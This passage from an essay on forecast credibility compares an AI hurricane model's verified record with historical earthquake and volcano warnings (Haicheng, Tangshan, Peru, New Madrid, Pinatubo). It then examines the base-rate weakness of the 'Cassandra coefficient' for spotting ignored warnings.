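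Some of the people who checked the model also helped to develop it. In August 2026 *Nature* published a paper on the model. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) lists among the paper's co-authors Musgrave, two people who wrote the official verification report, and James Franklin, the retired Hurricane Center official whose analysis Local 10 used. They therefore have an interest in the model's success, but they were measuring distances between published forecasts and observed storms, which other people can recalculate. DeepMind has also released the model.

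Forecasters added the model to their existing tools. In October 2025, about 40 of its 50 runs showed Hurricane Melissa reaching Category 5, the highest strength. A forecaster at the National Hurricane Center mentioned this in a public discussion but wrote that he was not ready to forecast that intensity because the storm's track was still uncertain. The Center later forecast Category 5, and Melissa struck Jamaica at that strength. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that the model had increased the forecasters' confidence. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, warned against judging it by one storm.

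In 2026 the Center included the model in some of the weighted averages it uses for guidance, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Averages work best when the forecasts in them err in different ways. Hogsett says that AI and physics-based forecasts do err differently, though they are not fully independent, because AI models are trained on past weather data that physics-based models helped to produce.

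Hogsett also says, in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The 2025 track errors don't support the claim about skill, at least for that season, but the claim about consistency has better support. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, the DeepMind model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts shifted much more than the official ones. Local 10 explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

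An excellent record on tracks also doesn't show that a model forecasts wind speed well. In 2025 the European AI model did well on tracks, but its wind speed forecasts were, according to Local 10, worse than simple averages from past storms. DeepMind's model did much better on wind speed, but *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that this model and an earlier one from DeepMind still tended to underestimate it. The Hurricane Center could discover such weaknesses within a season or two because it measures tracks and wind speeds separately and gets hundreds of outcomes a year, whereas earthquake forecasters have no comparable record.

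### Haicheng and Tangshan

In 1966, after two strong earthquakes in the Xingtai area, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai ordered a large monitoring programme to provide warnings. Its observers recorded small tremors, ground movements, changes in well water and unusual animal behaviour. By early 1975 the authorities had twice forecast a strong earthquake in part of Liaoning province, without giving a date. At the start of February, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area around Haicheng, a city of 90,000 people.

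On the evening of 4 February, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake destroyed or seriously damaged nearly 90% of the city's buildings. About 2,000 people died. According to an account published by the US Geological Survey, such an earthquake might ordinarily have caused 100,000 casualties. The account credited the lower toll to a prediction accurate enough for a massive evacuation that same day.

At first, foreigners had to take much of this on trust. The New Zealand seismologist Adams inspected the damage himself before writing *The Haicheng, China, earthquake of 4 February, 1975* (1976), but his companions on the visit included the head of the provincial earthquake service, who was one of the forecasters. The details of the prediction stayed secret for decades. In 2006 the seismologist Kelin Wang and three colleagues published a review of declassified documents and interviews. A blog post, *Successful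 Earthquake Prediction Secrets Revealed* (2007), describes the review as confirming that the prediction was legitimate, but the review's conclusions were more mixed.

Kelin Wang's group found that the authorities had made no official short-term prediction. On the day of the earthquake, a provincial scientist warned that a larger one was likely, and officials in Yingkou County ordered people out of their homes. Elsewhere the evacuation was very uneven, and many people left simply because the tremors frightened them. Local building styles and the time of day also kept deaths down. The small earthquakes were the most important evidence, but the Yingkou official who pressed for evacuation chose his timing because he believed that heavy autumn rain meant an earthquake before the end of winter, which fell on that day in the traditional Chinese calendar.

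His forecast came true, but the rule about rain gave no reason to expect an earthquake. The small earthquakes were real evidence, though far weaker than the outcome makes them seem. The American seismologist Lucy Jones estimated in 1985 that only about 6% of earthquakes in southern California are followed by a larger one nearby within five days. For the people of Haicheng, a chance like that could still have been reason enough to spend a freezing night outdoors.

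The success encouraged seismologists elsewhere. Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction* describes how they hoped in the 1970s to make prediction routine within a decade. But on 28 July 1976 an earthquake levelled Tangshan, an industrial city east of Beijing, and killed about 240,000 people by the official count. Some scientists had worried about the region, but there was no clear series of small earthquakes like the one at Haicheng, and the authorities issued no short-term warning.

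Qinglong, a county more than 100 km from Tangshan, did act. One of its officials had heard a seismologist say at a meeting that a strong earthquake might strike the region between 22 July and 5 August. County leaders told people to prepare, and many were sleeping outdoors when the earthquake struck. Almost nobody in the county died, although thousands of buildings reportedly collapsed. Qinglong's distance from the city also protected it. Nobody has a full count of the Chinese counties that prepared for earthquakes that never came. One person told China Daily (2010) that a government can't evacuate people for "every mad bark or slight tremor", and the cost of such preparations limits how often it can order them.

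### Two predictions that reviewers rejected

Brian Brady, a physicist at the US Bureau of Mines, studied how rock breaks in mines and concluded that the same mathematics applied to earthquakes. He and William Spence of the USGS forecast a series of huge earthquakes off the coast of Peru in 1981, the largest above magnitude 9. Brady changed the dates several times, but the best-known date for the first earthquake was 28 June.

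The US National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel of scientists that advised the government, reviewed the forecast in January 1981. Brady presented his theory, and the members questioned him. They found nothing in the theory or in the record of recent earthquakes to support his dates, places or magnitudes, and advised people not to take the prediction seriously. They couldn't promise that there would be no earthquake, because large ones are common in Peru.

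The alarm continued after the review. Peruvian newspapers had put the prediction on their front pages, and the scientists behind it worked for the same government that was now telling people to ignore it. Some residents left Lima, and by one rough estimate the losses, mainly from tourism, were $100 million. As the date approached, John Filson, a senior USGS official, flew to Lima to show he wasn't afraid to be there. Nothing happened on 28 June, and Brady withdrew the prediction in July. A USGS employee had complained that if Brady kept changing his dates, he would eventually be right by chance and many people would accept his theory.

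Nine years later, Iben Browning, an American business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, said there was about a 50% chance of a major earthquake around 3 December 1990 in the New Madrid area of Missouri, where several had struck in 1811 and 1812. He argued that the unusually strong pull of the Sun and Moon that day could set off an earthquake that was nearly ready to happen. Promotional material claimed that he had predicted the earthquake that hit the San Francisco area in October 1989.

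The same council set up a working group, which obtained a transcript of a talk Browning had given a week before the 1989 earthquake. He had said there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world, and had not mentioned California. The world has about 150 earthquakes of that size each year, or roughly three a week, so he had forecast an ordinary week. The group also rejected his argument about tides.

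Its report came out on 18 October 1990, after months of news coverage. By then, David Stewart, who directed an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, had publicly supported Browning. Residents bought earthquake insurance, and many schools planned to close on 3 December. Reporters gathered in the town of New Madrid that day, but no earthquake happened. People who trusted Browning because of his supposed success in 1989 were right to want a track record, but they had relied on his promoters' description of it.

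### Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began in April 1991. Scientists from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology, later joined by a USGS team, installed instruments around the mountain and studied the remains of earlier eruptions, which showed that Pinatubo erupted rarely but very violently. In late May the volcano's sulphur dioxide emissions rose about tenfold, a sign that molten rock was close to the surface.

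The scientists set up five alert levels, each with a stated meaning, rather than naming a date. Level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 within 24 hours. Officials could decide in advance what to do at each level, and other volcanologists could judge whether the measurements justified the level announced.

Many people were still hard to persuade. Few had thought of Pinatubo as dangerous, and local officials feared the cost of an unnecessary evacuation. The scientists showed officials and residents a video by the French volcanologist Maurice Krafft of fast-moving clouds of hot gas and ash and the destruction they cause. It corrected people's ideas of how much they could lose, though it was not evidence that Pinatubo was about to erupt.

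On 10 June the United States moved about 14,500 people out of Clark Air Base, near the volcano. The first large eruption came two days later and the main one on 15 June. The Philippine authorities had widened the evacuation zone in stages, eventually to 40 km. The USGS and its Philippine partners later estimated that the warnings saved at least 5,000 lives. Several hundred people died, many of them when roofs collapsed under ash that a typhoon had soaked.

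### Why people believed these warnings

The cases don't show a simple connection between how good the evidence was and how many people acted on it.

| Case | Record open to inspection | Mechanism others could check | Independent review | Cost of acting | Main source of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hurricane model | Yes | Partly | Yes, though some reviewers were co-developers | Low for forecasters | Measured errors |
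| Haicheng | No | Partly, through the small earthquakes | Only afterwards | A freezing night outdoors | Local officials and tremors people felt |
| Tangshan (Qinglong) | No | No | None beforehand | Nights outdoors in summer | County officials |
| Peru | No successes to inspect | Reviewers found no support for it | Yes, five months before the date | Leaving a capital city | The forecasters' government jobs |
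| New Madrid | No, only claimed successes | Yes, and it failed | Yes, but six weeks before the date | Closed schools, insurance | Claimed record, an academic's support |
| Pinatubo | Little for this volcano | Yes | Two institutes worked together | Tens of thousands of people leaving home | The scientists, then visible eruptions |

People in Lima and Missouri could not assess the theories themselves, so they had to decide whom to believe. Brady and the panel that rejected his prediction could both claim the authority of the US government. Independent review helped people who already trusted the reviewers, but gave everyone else one more expert opinion to weigh. Timing also mattered, since the report on Browning came after schools and families had started making plans. Similarly, viewers who received an algorithm's advice after forming their own opinion made little use of it.

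Hurricane forecasters were in a much better position. They had used the same measurements of error for decades, had their own forecasts to compare with the model's, and received new results every few days during the season. They could also give the model more weight as evidence accumulated, instead of having to choose between following it and ignoring it. Even so, Franklin told Freedman that AI models were "kind of a black box", because physics does not limit their output. A long record can overcome this unease for ordinary storms, but forecasters have less reason to trust the model when a storm behaves unlike any in its training data.

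The Pinatubo scientists had no long record of forecasts for that volcano, but they could explain what their instruments measured and why it mattered. Each new sign of activity before the main eruption supported or weakened that explanation.

None of these forecasters was near-perfect. Tornado warnings are right about one time in four, and the Hurricane Center sizes the cone on its maps to contain only two-thirds of its past errors in storm position. The earthquake forecasters made too few clear predictions to estimate their accuracy well. These cases are therefore evidence of what leads people to believe and act on ordinary forecasts, not of how to verify a near-perfect forecaster.

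### Looking for Cassandras

In Greek myth, Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra the power of prophecy. When she rejected him, he cursed her so that nobody would believe her prophecies. Her forecasts were always right, but when she warned the Trojans about the wooden horse, they brought it into the city anyway.

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked on White House security, looked for modern examples in their 2017 book *Warnings*. One is Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who repeatedly told American regulators that the investor Bernard Madoff was a fraud. Madoff showed his clients an almost unbroken record of invented gains. Markopolos argued that the strategy Madoff described could not have produced those returns, partly because it would have required more options contracts than existed. Regulators could have checked this argument without trusting either man, but for years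 they failed to follow it up properly.

From such cases, Clarke and Eddy compiled 24 features of warnings that people wrongly ignore. They grouped these by whether they concern the warning, the decision-makers, the warner or the critics. For instance, the danger may never have happened before, responsibility may be spread over many officials, the warner may be a recognized expert who relies on data but has an abrasive manner, and the critics may have careers or money at stake. Someone assessing a new warning judges how strongly each feature is present. Clarke and Eddy call the result the Cassandra coefficient and use it to pick out warnings that deserve closer attention.

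Their past cases all involve disasters that happened. Such a sample can show how often correct warners have these features, but not how often mistaken ones do, and both are needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. Suppose 1,000 experts have each given a warning that was ignored, and ten of them are right. If nine of those ten have a high coefficient, and so do 30% of the other 990 (297 people), then only nine of the 306 high scorers are right, or about 3%.

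Brady would probably have scored quite highly. He was a qualified scientist with data and a detailed theory, he warned of a disaster larger than any in Peru's recorded history, and he persisted when established experts dismissed him. He might have become a famous Cassandra if the earthquake had happened, but it didn't, so he is unlikely to appear in a book about ignored warnings.

To test the coefficient, researchers would have to score warnings before anyone knew the outcomes, including those that seemed foolish, and then count how many came true. Clarke and Eddy made a start by also discussing warnings about dangers that had not yet occurred. One was a pandemic, which arrived less than three years after the book came out. This counts in their favour, but many public health experts already expected a pandemic eventually. Several of the other warnings have no deadline, so nobody can ever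 prove them wrong.

A method could still be useful if only three in every hundred warnings it finds are correct. Under the cost-loss model, a 3% chance of a $1 billion disaster would justify a $1 million investigation that could prevent it, since that requires a probability of only 0.1%. It would not justify a $100 million evacuation, which requires 10%.
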